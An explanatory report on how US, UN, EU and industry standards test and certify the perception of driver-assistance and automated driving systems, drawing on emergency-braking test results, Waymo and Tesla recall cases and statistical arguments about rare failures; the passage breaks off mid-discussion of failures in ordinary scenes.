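FMVSS 127 is the US federal standard for automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance function. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires the function to work between 10 and 145 km/h when the car is about to hit a vehicle ahead, and between 10 and 73 km/h when it is about to hit a pedestrian. In the tests, the car has to warn the driver and then brake without touching the dummy.

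The tests cover a narrower range of speeds than the requirement. The car approaches a stopped vehicle at 10 to 80 km/h with nobody braking, or at 70 to 100 km/h with the brakes applied one second after the warning. The tester may pick any speed within those ranges, so a manufacturer can't tune its software to a single speed.

Daylight tests require at least 2,000 lux, and dark tests allow at most 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon. Testers run the dark tests once with low beams and once with high beams. The dark tests address a weakness that IIHS found in older pedestrian systems, which made no difference on unlit roads. Tests with a vehicle ahead take place only in daylight.

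FMVSS 127 rules out testing in rain, fog or smoke, on a wet road, or with dirty sensors. Testers also may not drive approximately towards or away from the sun when it is less than 15 degrees above the horizon. A car can therefore pass without being tested in fog, dust or low sun, the conditions in NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD (Supervised).

The standard requires the car to detect when something blocks a sensor and to show the driver a warning light. But it sets no limit on how long that may take or how often the car may miss a blockage. NHTSA has proposed a procedure for checking this function, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*.

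Two tests check for false alarms. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks. In the other, described in 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, it drives between two stationary vehicles outside its path. The car fails if it adds at least 0.25 g (about 2.5 metres per second squared) of deceleration to the driver's own braking. Neither test takes place under a bridge or an overhead sign, although Land Line's *NHTSA* reports complaints from truck drivers that the shadow of an overpass can set off false braking.

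A pass shows that the function can detect a dummy in good weather, by day and by night, but is weak evidence of how often the function fails. A car that fails one run in 20 at random has a 60% chance of completing ten runs without a failure. Showing that it fails fewer than one run in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without a collision. The two false-alarm tests are even weaker evidence, since 12 million kilometres of driving were needed to support a limit on false braking in the earlier example.

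### The dispute over FMVSS 127

No manufacturer has to comply with FMVSS 127 yet. NHTSA issued the standard in May 2024, set a deadline of September 2029 for most manufacturers, and left it largely unchanged after the industry petitioned for revisions. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's trade group, challenged the standard in court in January 2025. The case has been on hold since February 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

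On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars struggled at high speeds and in low light. The extension is still a proposal, although some headlines call it final.

NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year. On that estimate, a two-year delay would eventually lead to about 720 more deaths, or fewer if manufacturers improve their systems anyway. According to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, the trade group calls the standard practically impossible to meet with available technology, and singles out the requirement to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 100 km/h. The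 group also predicts that cars built to the standard will drive erratically.

That prediction deserves some weight, even though it comes from an interested party. A car fails the standard if it hits an obstacle even once, but the standard tests for false alarms in only two situations. A manufacturer under pressure to pass could therefore lower its detection threshold and accept more false braking on real roads.

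Euro NCAP, a European consumer-testing body, also uses fixed tests, but a car doesn't need a Euro NCAP rating to go on sale. Its 2026 protocols score safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and what happens after a crash. The manufacturer predicts how the car will perform at each speed in each crash-avoidance scenario, and Euro NCAP's laboratories check a sample of those predictions. A car can earn partial credit for slowing down before it hits the dummy, whereas it would fail FMVSS 127 for hitting it. Partial credit helps buyers compare imperfect cars, but the final score is an average, so a poor result in one area may not show.

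### A declared detection range

UN Regulation 157 covers a level 3 ADS that keeps a car in its lane on motorways. The introduction to the regulation, as reproduced by MarkLines, limits the original version to 60 km/h and to roads that have a physical barrier between opposing lanes of traffic and are closed to pedestrians and cyclists. A later amendment raised the speed limit to 130 km/h.

The manufacturer declares how far ahead the car can detect other road users. The regulation sets a minimum for each top speed:

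| Top speed | Minimum forward detection range |
|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m |
| 80 km/h | 60 m |
| 100 km/h | 90 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m |

Above 60 km/h, these distances closely match the stopping distance of a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, that car needs 148 metres to stop.

Because no car can achieve its declared range in all weather, the regulation requires the ADS to detect conditions that shorten the range and compensate, for example by slowing down, handing over to the driver or not switching on. If fog halves a range of 150 metres, the same stopping calculation gives a top speed of 90 km/h. Detecting degradation is therefore part of the approval, whereas FMVSS 127 requires it only for blocked sensors.

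A technical service (a test organisation that the approval authority appoints) checks on a track that the car detects a road user at the declared distance or farther. It also assesses the manufacturer's description of how the car responds to poor conditions. But the regulation doesn't set the share of road users the car has to detect at that distance. A system that detects only 90% of vehicles at 150 metres would have a 59% chance of passing five independent runs.

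Regulation 157 also covers perception errors that occur when the equipment has no fault. A single such error should not lead to a hazardous event, and the manufacturer has to show the technical service how its design prevents this. The provision applies whether or not a person could see what caused the error. The manufacturer would probably point to a second sensor channel, and the technical service would then have to judge how independent the two channels are.

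### The safety case in UN Regulation 185 and GTR 26

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for ADSs in general, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules have two texts, one for each of two treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) belongs to a treaty that also includes the US and China, and its members write it into their own law.

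Japan's representative explained, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), that both rely more on a safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after launch than on strict tests with pass marks. The manufacturer has to use simulation, track tests and driving on real roads to show that the automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk. An auditor examines the manufacturer's safety management system, the procedures it uses to find and control risks.

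An automated driving system must be as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats this driver as a general concept. Each manufacturer explains how it applies the concept, and no method is considered better than another. One company could compare crash rates, while another could simulate an attentive driver in the same situation, as Waymo did after the Santa Monica collision. An authority could accept both but would have no common scale for ranking them.

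Neither text sets a maximum miss rate for perception. A manufacturer has to derive one from its safety target, as in BMW's framework, and justify every step of the derivation.

The rules also cover what the car must do when it is outside its ODD or something fails. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that some features rely on a person who can take over and others don't. If that person doesn't respond, or there is no such person, the car has to bring itself to a mitigated risk condition, the UN's counterpart to California's minimal risk condition. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the manufacturer also has to describe how each feature responds to failures, for example through redundancy, different types of system, fallback operation or withdrawal of a function.

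The same June amendments require manufacturers to document the limits of each simulation tool. They also require the car to record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after. Those images should help investigators tell a missed pedestrian from a planning error, but they won't help with a silent failure that never leads to a recorded event.

Under the draft, authorities can evaluate the test evidence and demand demonstrations, audits or further tests, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). How much a pass shows therefore depends on the authority. An authority whose engineers can rerun a simulation, or ask for the raw error counts, will learn far more than one that only checks whether the document is complete.

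### Gaps that regulators are still working on

The definition of "road user" affects what perception has to detect. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals. Other experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, and the experts put off the question.

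According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK pointed out in October that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision. An authority can hardly refuse approval on a point it has no agreed way to check. The UK also found nothing on when a system may switch back on after a fault clears, which affects availability.

Japan raised concerns about end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. After a crash, it can be hard to find the cause or even reproduce the behaviour. Japan proposed to identify the issues first and then consider whether such systems need their own requirements. A safety case suits these systems better than a test of the list of detected objects, but the manufacturer then has less evidence about perception in particular.

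The European Commission proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, like the one in Wuhan. It also wants to use early warning signs such as near misses. In a set of recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, one measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen sample of normal driving 88% of the time. Such measures can reveal a perception error that made the car follow too closely, but not one that happened on an empty road.

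A guidance document is meant to settle how authorities interpret the rules and what evidence they expect. It went to the UN forum in November as an informal paper, and the forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### Which rules apply now

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027 for countries that have not opted out. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that the new rules were expected to take effect in about a month.

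GTR 26 binds manufacturers only where a country has adopted it into national law. Countries in the treaty are expected to start a national process to adopt all or part of it, and a country that decides it can't has to explain why in writing. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) set out this procedure in January, when the agency asked for comments on the draft. The US supported the text but has not made it law.

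The US therefore has no federal standard for the perception of an ADS. NHTSA is developing performance requirements for automated vehicles, according to Truck News' *NHTSA proposes removing brake pedal from automated vehicles*. It is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and testing, and will take comments until July 2027. In June 2026 it withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). For now, the federal government controls ADS perception mostly through NHTSA's power to investigate defects and seek recalls, which NHTSA is using in the Tesla case and can use only after cars are on the road.

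The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in Regulation 2022/1426. According to the preamble, an automated driving system (ADS) is too complex to assess by tests alone, so the manufacturer also has to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk. An annex gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for putting an ADS on the market, whereas the UN texts give no number.

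The US road death rate in the first half of 2026 was about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour of driving, assuming an average speed of 30 mph. The EU figure is about a third of that. By the zero-failure rule, showing directly that a system meets the EU figure would take 30 million hours of driving without a death.

The 10⁻⁷ figure also applies to the whole vehicle. If one severe crash in ten is fatal, it corresponds to one severe crash per million hours, the target used in the earlier worked example. That example allowed perception one relevant error every 400,000 hours, assuming that one error in five causes a severe crash. The regulation doesn't specify the one-in-five fraction, so a manufacturer that assumed one in 50 could allow perception ten times as many errors and still cite the same 10⁻⁷.

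China is writing mandatory standards for both driver assistance and automated driving systems (ADSs). Its industry ministry published a draft for driver assistance in September 2025 and planned to apply it from January 2027. In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working group that the national ADS regulation builds on the draft GTR but adds more detailed provisions.

A separate UN regulation covers driver assistance systems that steer and brake under a driver's supervision. Its introduction, also on EUR-Lex, accepts that such a system may not follow every country's traffic rules, because the driver's continued involvement makes up for that. It also warns that drivers may rely on the system too much, which weakens the first point, since a driver who does so won't make up for the system's errors.

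### What the technical standards require of a network

Safety cases usually draw on industry standards. Under ISO 26262, the standard for faults, the developer rates each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control it. Ratings run from A to D, and the target for D is fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour. This target covers hardware faults, such as a memory chip corrupting data, but not a network missing a cyclist when the hardware is working correctly.

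ISO 26262 sets no failure rate for software. It relies on methods such as tests that run every branch of the code, and reviews. These methods work poorly on a neural network, whose code mostly multiplies and adds long lists of numbers. A single photograph of an empty road runs nearly all of that code, so a test can reach high coverage without checking whether the network detects pedestrians.

Under ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies, the developer looks for triggering conditions, tests the known hazardous scenarios and gathers evidence that the unknown ones are rare enough. The developer also decides what "rare enough" means. The standard includes a calculation for emergency braking, but only as an example.

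ISO/PAS 8800 applies these ideas to AI components. The developer derives safety requirements for the network, specifies what the training and test data must cover, builds an argument that the network meets the requirements, and watches for problems after release. ISO/TS 5083 covers the design and testing of a whole level 3 or level 4 vehicle. UL 4600 lists what a safety case has to address and requires an independent assessment.

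| Standard | Main requirement for a learned component | Numerical failure limit for it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Control of faults in the hardware and software that run it | None; the hourly targets are for hardware |
| ISO 21448 | Search for triggering conditions; evidence that remaining risk is acceptable | None; the developer sets the criterion |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements, suitable data, an argument that the network meets them | None |
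| ISO/TS 5083 | Evidence that the network fits into a safe vehicle | None |
| UL 4600 | Stated miss and false-alarm rates within a safety case | None; it doesn't set the values |

Leaving the column empty is reasonable because the tolerable miss rate depends on the rest of the car. But it also means a buyer can't tell from the phrase "developed to ISO 21448" how many pedestrians a car misses.

### What a certificate covers

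A company seeking certification to an ISO standard hires a certification body, since ISO itself doesn't certify anyone. The body's auditors check whether the company's procedures, or the documents for a particular product, meet the standard. The certificate covers the scope written on it, as of the date of the audit.

An auditor who compared SMIRK's test report with its written requirements should notice that the testers relaxed the five-image rule from 1% to 3%. But the auditor could not check in the same way whether 1% was the right limit.

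Two companies can therefore hold the same certificate even if one's network misses ten times as many pedestrians as the other's, as long as each company met its own requirements. The certificate still has some value as evidence of how a company works, because a company that records its errors and traces each one to a cause will probably build a better network than one that doesn't. But it doesn't establish a failure rate, which requires evidence about the car itself.

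The difference matters more as updates become frequent. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a certified management system for AI that would cover data, testing and changes to models, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). One aim is to avoid approving each new model again, which is practical because an authority can't repeat a full approval every month. But a new version can be worse than the last even if every procedure was followed, so the authority would still need a test that each version must pass.

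### Fixed thresholds or outcomes

One argument for outcome-based rules is that they can cover different kinds of vehicle. Regulation 185 applies to buses and trucks as well as cars, and no list of tests would suit both a motorway truck and a city robotaxi. A list also leaves out some conditions, as IIHS's standard daytime test for pedestrian braking left out darkness. A manufacturer with a general duty to show that its car is safe has to consider darkness even if no test covers it.

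Fixed thresholds are easier to enforce because anyone with a test track and a dummy can repeat the test, and the manufacturer can't choose its own pass mark. Consumer Reports' *NHTSA Protects Consumer Safety, Leaves Strong Automatic Emergency Braking Rule Intact* supports FMVSS 127 for its strong performance requirements. Twenty manufacturers had earlier promised to fit emergency braking voluntarily, and by the end of 2023 each had it on at least 95% of its new vehicles. But critics pointed out that the promise didn't guarantee that the systems worked well.

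The dispute over the deadline is an argument for thresholds. Because the standard specifies what cars have to do, NHTSA could say that 2025 cars fall short. If each manufacturer had written a safety case for its own emergency braking, it could have chosen a requirement that its cars already met, and the weakness at high speed and in the dark might never have become public.

Confidentiality makes this worse, because manufacturers regard much of the evidence in a safety case as a trade secret, as Tesla did with its data on photon counting. Without access to that evidence, the public could not judge the case and would have to trust that the authority asked hard questions.

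Thresholds work best for conditions that a tester can stage, such as a dark road or a blocked sensor, while a limit on rare errors needs the kind of evidence found in a safety case. A regulator could combine the two by requiring the safety case to state miss rates and false-braking rates for each main condition in the ODD, setting limits on some of these rates, and checking a sample of the conditions on a test track. Regulation 157 comes closest to this because it requires a declared detection range, but it would also need a detection rate at that range.

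## Whether tests in visible conditions support claims about other failures

A tester can stage darkness, fog or glare and count what a car misses. Suppose an ADS does well in all of them, and its developer concludes that its overall failure rate is low. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The system performs well in each tested condition.
2. The tested cases represent those the car meets on the road.
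3. The named conditions cover the main causes of failure.
4. Failures without a visible cause are no more frequent than failures in the tested conditions.

The premises fit together as a sum:

total failure rate = rate in tested conditions + rate from other causes a person could name + rate without a visible cause

Tests measure the first term if premises 1 and 2 hold. Under premise 3, the second term is small, and under premise 4, the third is no larger than the first. If tests support a limit of one failure per million hours on the first term, and other nameable causes add a tenth of that, the total is at most 2.1 failures per million hours. Without premise 4, the tests put no upper limit on the total.

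### Five runs in the dark

Premise 1 is the easiest to check because a laboratory can repeat a track test any number of times, though in practice it does so only a handful of times. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) lists the individual runs behind the 60% average for avoiding collisions at night. Four cars each drove five times towards a dummy in ordinary clothes, at 40 km/h, with low beams and no street lighting. The Toyota Camry avoided the dummy five times, the Tesla Model 3 four times, the Honda Accord twice and the Chevrolet Malibu once.

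The Malibu's results varied so much across five runs meant to be identical that a single run could have greatly overstated or understated its performance. The car stopped with 1.2 metres to spare in one run, braked but still hit the dummy at between 11 and 35 km/h in three, and neither warned nor braked in one.

Even the Camry's perfect score is weak evidence about its failure rate, because a car that fails in 45% of such encounters still has a 5% chance of passing five in a row.

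The same tests suggest that a car may not always do better in conditions where people see more easily. In daylight, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, the Tesla warned the driver every time but never applied its automatic brakes. It hit the dummy in two of the five runs, at about 26 km/h. In the other three it stopped 14 to 22 centimetres short, but only because the test driver released the accelerator after the warning and the electric motor slowed the car. At night it braked automatically in all five runs and hit the dummy once, at 14 km/h. Five runs per condition are too few to show that this car performs better in the dark, but the results are a reason to test in daylight as well.

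### Clothes that people see and cars miss

Premise 2 has a reasonable defence. Test designers choose common types of fatal crash, and they build dummies to look like people to cameras and other sensors. A car that brakes for the dummy should therefore brake for a person.

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) report IIHS tests of how a dummy's clothing affects pedestrian emergency braking, a driver-assistance function. IIHS made 167 night-time runs with three small SUVs from model year 2023, all equipped with the function. The SUVs drove at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy that crossed from the near or the far side of the road.

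The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, black trousers with a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Strips in that pattern help drivers recognise the movement of a walking person. The researchers also set the light on the crossing to none, 10 lux or 20 lux, the level that US federal guidance recommends. They ran each combination up to three times from each side.

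The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one run. The other two cars hit it in more than 80% of theirs. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives their average reduction in speed on low beams:

| Car | Light on crossing | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
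| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the strips under any lighting. The Mazda performed better with the jacket on a dark crossing but worse with it on a well-lit one. No simple rule based on how visible a pedestrian is to people predicts that pattern.

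Kidd and Spivey don't know the cause, but they suggest that the two systems may have registered the strips as separate segments instead of one human form. Two of the three SUVs had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the two that didn't respond to the strips had both types of sensor.

The Honda had earned IIHS's second-highest rating, "advanced", for pedestrian braking at night. The dummy in that rating test wears a black shirt and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that a standard dummy may encourage manufacturers to design for that dummy, and they recommend varying its clothes.

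Real road workers wear strips on fluorescent yellow or orange, which IIHS did not test. AAA did so later in 2025, with an outfit that meets the US standard for such clothing. In daylight it did no harm. At night the results split by car:

| Collisions avoided at night | Ordinary clothes | High-visibility clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
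| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four | 60% | 65% |

Although the average went up, the Accord did worse. It braked in three of its five runs towards the ordinary dummy, but hit the dummy in the road worker's outfit all five times, at full speed and without a warning. If clothing made no difference, chance would produce a split that uneven about one time in 12. IIHS's result makes this more convincing, because the CR-V also failed to respond to the dummy in the reflective jacket.

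A car that passes a night test with one dummy can still fail with another that a driver would find easier to see. The Subaru and the Camry show that this weakness isn't inherent in emergency braking. Buyers comparing night ratings could not have told which cars had it.

### From artificial damage to natural change

Developers often test a network by adding blur, noise or artificial frost to ordinary images. This takes little work because the altered images keep their original labels. These tests support premise 2 only if a network that performs well despite artificial damage also performs well under natural changes, such as new places, cameras or clothes.

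Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions. A network that does better on familiar images usually does better on new ones too, so they measured the gain beyond that:

effective robustness = accuracy on new images − accuracy expected from the score on familiar images

If networks that score 75% on familiar images typically score 63% on new ones, a network that scores 75% and 68% has an effective robustness of five points, the difference between 68% and 63%. Taori and colleagues found that networks robust to artificially damaged images often had little or no effective robustness to natural changes. Training on larger and more varied image collections helped in several cases. Consistent with that finding, CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from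 the web, closed much more of the gap between familiar and new images a year later.

Accuracy on familiar data can still be a useful guide to accuracy on new data. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues plotted the accuracy of many networks on familiar images against their accuracy on new ones, for several kinds of image. After rescaling, the points often fell close to a straight line, so networks that were more accurate on familiar images were also more accurate on new ones. The relation was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for tissue samples from a different hospital. A developer therefore has to check that the relation holds for the change in question, which requires labelled images from the new setting.

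The line also predicts only average performance. A pedestrian detector that finds 98% of people in a new city, as predicted, could still miss every road worker.

In recent work on driving, Pavlitska and colleagues list poor generalisation to unfamiliar scenes and poor robustness to disturbed inputs as separate limitations, each with its own safety goal. The hazard they give for poor generalisation is a fatal collision with an object that the network fails to detect in unseen conditions, when no driver can step in soon enough. Their remedies for unseen objects are to detect unfamiliar inputs and to train on altered copies of existing images (data augmentation).

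The 2020 results are a reason to doubt the second remedy if the alterations are artificial. They come from classifiers of everyday photographs, so the effect in a current driving system could be larger or smaller. A manufacturer could measure the effect by training one network on altered copies and another on the same number of new road images, then testing both in a city that appears in neither training set.

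### How complete a catalogue can be

For premise 3, the best support is a systematic catalogue of what can go wrong. Situation coverage, a measure that researchers at the University of York proposed in 2015, is the share of such a catalogue that a developer has tested:

situation coverage = situations tested / situations in the catalogue

The catalogue is a grid with one axis for each type of circumstance, such as lighting or obstacles, and each cell is one combination of these circumstances. A developer with 60% situation coverage can list the 40% of situations still to be tested, which is an advantage over driving around and relying on chance to encounter them.

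The coverage measure does not account for situations outside the grid. Shahbeigi and colleagues use a grid for their 252 combinations of camera degradation. They exclude factors that only affect the frame rate or cause dropped frames, because these leave the content of each image intact. However, a run of dropped frames can still make a tracker lose a pedestrian. The list of factors they build on also omits corner cases such as reflections that create ghost objects. Because the grid describes only the state of the camera, a developer could reach 100% coverage without testing how the system handles a reflective jacket or a chain across a driveway.

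### What crash and recall records give as the cause

In the 2018 Tempe crash, a pedestrian was crossing away from a crosswalk, a case that the designers of Uber's prototype ADS had left out, according to NTSB findings quoted by Streetsblog SF (2019). Such crossings are not unusual. At the NTSB's request, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists along about 500 feet of the road on one day that June, although a nearby musical event probably raised the numbers. The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route that Uber had mapped in advance, but repeated driving on that road had not led the designers to add the missing case.

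The perception system kept changing how it classified the woman, but that was only part of the cause. Uber had also designed the car not to brake in an emergency if braking could only make a crash less severe, and the operator was watching a television show on a phone. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the operators in each car from two to one, as Fortune (2019) reports.

Waymo's recalls give a more recent sample of failures in a commercial ADS. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo lists four circumstances that had to coincide for such a collision:

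- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driving surface.
- Perception gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The perception system detected the pole but incorrectly estimated how much damage hitting it would do. A better map, or a parked bicycle beside the pole, would have hidden the error. A tester who varies one circumstance at a time would probably miss it, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly. With twenty yes-or-no circumstances, there are 4,845 sets of four that could occur together.

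A year later, Waymo recalled 1,212 systems because its cars had hit chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo attributes them to how the system detected the object or how it responded, so it is unclear how many involved perception failures. Waymo says it had identified these barriers as a weakness before NHTSA began asking about them, which suggests its own review of road data worked better here than a fixed list of visibility tests would have.

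Two later recalls concern mainly what the cars did after detecting something. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off too early. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. In the flooded-road recall of May 2026, the car had detected the water and driven on.

The clearest perception failure is in the freeway recall of summer 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix that April in which Waymo cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. On 18 May, seven more cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo says these cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

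| Case | Part played by perception |
|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Partial: it detected the woman but kept changing her label |
| Waymo, pole | Partial: it detected the pole but misjudged the damage |
| Waymo, gates and chains | Unclear: detection or response |
| Waymo, school buses | Small: the cars had stopped, then moved off |
| Waymo, flooded road | Small: it detected the water |
| Waymo, freeway closures | Large in Phoenix, unclear in the Bay Area |

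Waymo does not give fog, glare or darkness as a cause in the pole, gate or freeway recalls, so passing tests in those conditions would have given little protection against these failures. Recalls are a biased sample, because a weakness that a visibility test reveals before launch never leads to a recall. But premise 3 depends on which failures remain after testing, and the failures behind these recalls did.

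The freeway case also shows that a whole class of errors is hard to fix. After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures that included improving awareness of closures, but the Bay Area events followed in May. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and by 29 June it had installed new software that was better at recognizing construction zones.

Another case closed in 2026 involved both visible and other causes. Tesla's Smart Summon moves a car through a car park while its owner supervises from a phone, so it counts as driver assistance. Carrier Management (2026) reports that NHTSA ended its investigation of Summon crashes after software updates helped the system detect obstacles and blocked cameras and respond to gates. Some updates dealt with snow or condensation on the cameras. Others extended what the system could recognise through a clean lens, including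 one in November 2025 that added detections from a separate neural network. Electrek quotes NHTSA as saying that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists.

### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

No catalogue can list what its authors haven't thought of, but a developer can estimate how often such events occur. The method comes from Alan Turing's codebreaking work in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Applied to driving, the Good-Turing estimate is:

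share of future events of unseen kinds ≈ kinds recorded exactly once / events recorded

An event here is one occurrence of a triggering condition. Engineers sort events into kinds, such as "chain across a driveway". If they have recorded 10,000 events and 120 of those were each the only one of its kind, about 1.2% of future events will be of kinds not yet recorded.

If one event is removed at random from the 10,000 in the record, the chance that its kind no longer appears among the remaining 9,999 is 120 in 10,000, because 120 of the events are the only ones of their kind. The next event on the road relates to the record much as the removed event relates to the other 9,999, so the chance that it is of an unrecorded kind is about the same.

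To turn this share into a failure rate, the developer also needs to know how often triggering events occur and how often the unseen kinds lead to a relevant perception error. If a car meets a triggering event every ten hours, it meets one of an unseen kind about every 830 hours. If one in 100 of those leads to a relevant error, such errors occur about every 83,000 hours. The earlier worked example allowed one every 400,000 hours from all causes together. To stay within that allowance, the system could make a relevant error in no more than about one in 480 events of unseen kinds, and the Good-Turing estimate gives no information about whether it can meet that limit.

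With 120 single cases, chance alone makes the 1.2% estimate uncertain by 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points. The estimate also holds only if future driving resembles the driving in the record. A move from Phoenix to Denver, for example, brings snow ploughs and ice, which the old count of single cases can't account for.

The result also depends on how finely the engineers sort events. If they group chains, gates and bollards as "barriers", the number of single cases falls and the catalogue looks more complete, though the car is no better at detecting chains. They should therefore decide on the categories before they count, and put two events in the same category only if a system that handles one can be expected to handle the other.

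Silent failures are the biggest problem, because an event enters the record only if the car, the driver or a reviewer notices it. If a network misses a pedestrian on the far pavement and nothing happens, there may be no entry. The 1.2% therefore applies to the kinds of event that people notice, and failures without a visible cause are likely to be missing from both the numerator and the denominator.

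### Fleet mileage and rare scenarios

Tesla has made a much stronger claim about rare events in a post that NHTSA quotes in its July 2026 letter. Tesla says its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, about as much as a person drives in 50 years, and concludes that "FSD can react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare".

The argument has some merit. At that pace the fleet covers about 75 billion miles a year, so it encounters a scenario that arises once in a billion miles about every five days. Tesla can collect examples of it and train on them, while a company with 1,000 cars might wait decades for one.

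"No matter how rare" doesn't follow, though. If 100,000 different strange scenarios each occurred once in 100 billion miles, the fleet would not meet 47% of them in a year. Although each is extremely rare, together they would occur once in a million miles, so someone who drives half a million miles would have a 39% chance of meeting at least one, and a 21% chance of meeting one that the fleet did not see that year.

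How quickly more driving helps depends on how rare the unseen kinds are. Take the record of 10,000 events with 1.2% of future events still of unseen kinds, and collect ten times as many:

| If each unseen kind makes up | Kinds seen exactly twice so far | Unseen share after 100,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 events | About 60 | Almost zero |
| 1 in 10 million events | Almost none | 1.19% |

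A large fleet soon solves the problem in the first row but makes very little progress in the second. A developer can get an idea of which row applies by counting the kinds recorded exactly twice, and Tesla could publish that count without revealing how its network works.

Meeting a scenario can improve FSD only if the car records it, someone or something recognises that it matters, and Tesla trains on it. A test then has to show that the new version handles the scenario without getting worse elsewhere. The 75 billion miles a year probably include a lot of human driving, since they average over 23,000 for each of the 3.2 million cars in NHTSA's FSD investigation. Human driving can supply training examples, but it doesn't show what FSD would have done. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode, which would separate human driving from FSD driving.

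The best evidence against the claim comes from glare, fog and airborne dust, which NHTSA describes as relatively common and which figure in the nine crashes it is investigating. Tesla's fleet must have driven into low sun an enormous number of times before those crashes. If that much exposure did not ensure a safe reaction to glare, one exposure or none can't ensure a safe reaction to a rarer scenario.

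NHTSA asks Tesla whether the statement matches what FSD is designed to do and how it has performed in testing or on the road, whether the statement implies more capability than FSD has, and whether Tesla plans to correct it. A driver who believes the statement may pay less attention in the unusual situations where FSD most needs supervision.

### Failures in ordinary scenes

Premise 4 is about how often failures happen, which depends on both how well the network perceives in each condition and how much driving takes place in that condition. The premise seems plausible if we consider only perception, because poor visibility usually makes perception worse. If a network finds most pedestrians in fog, it should find nearly all of them in clear air.

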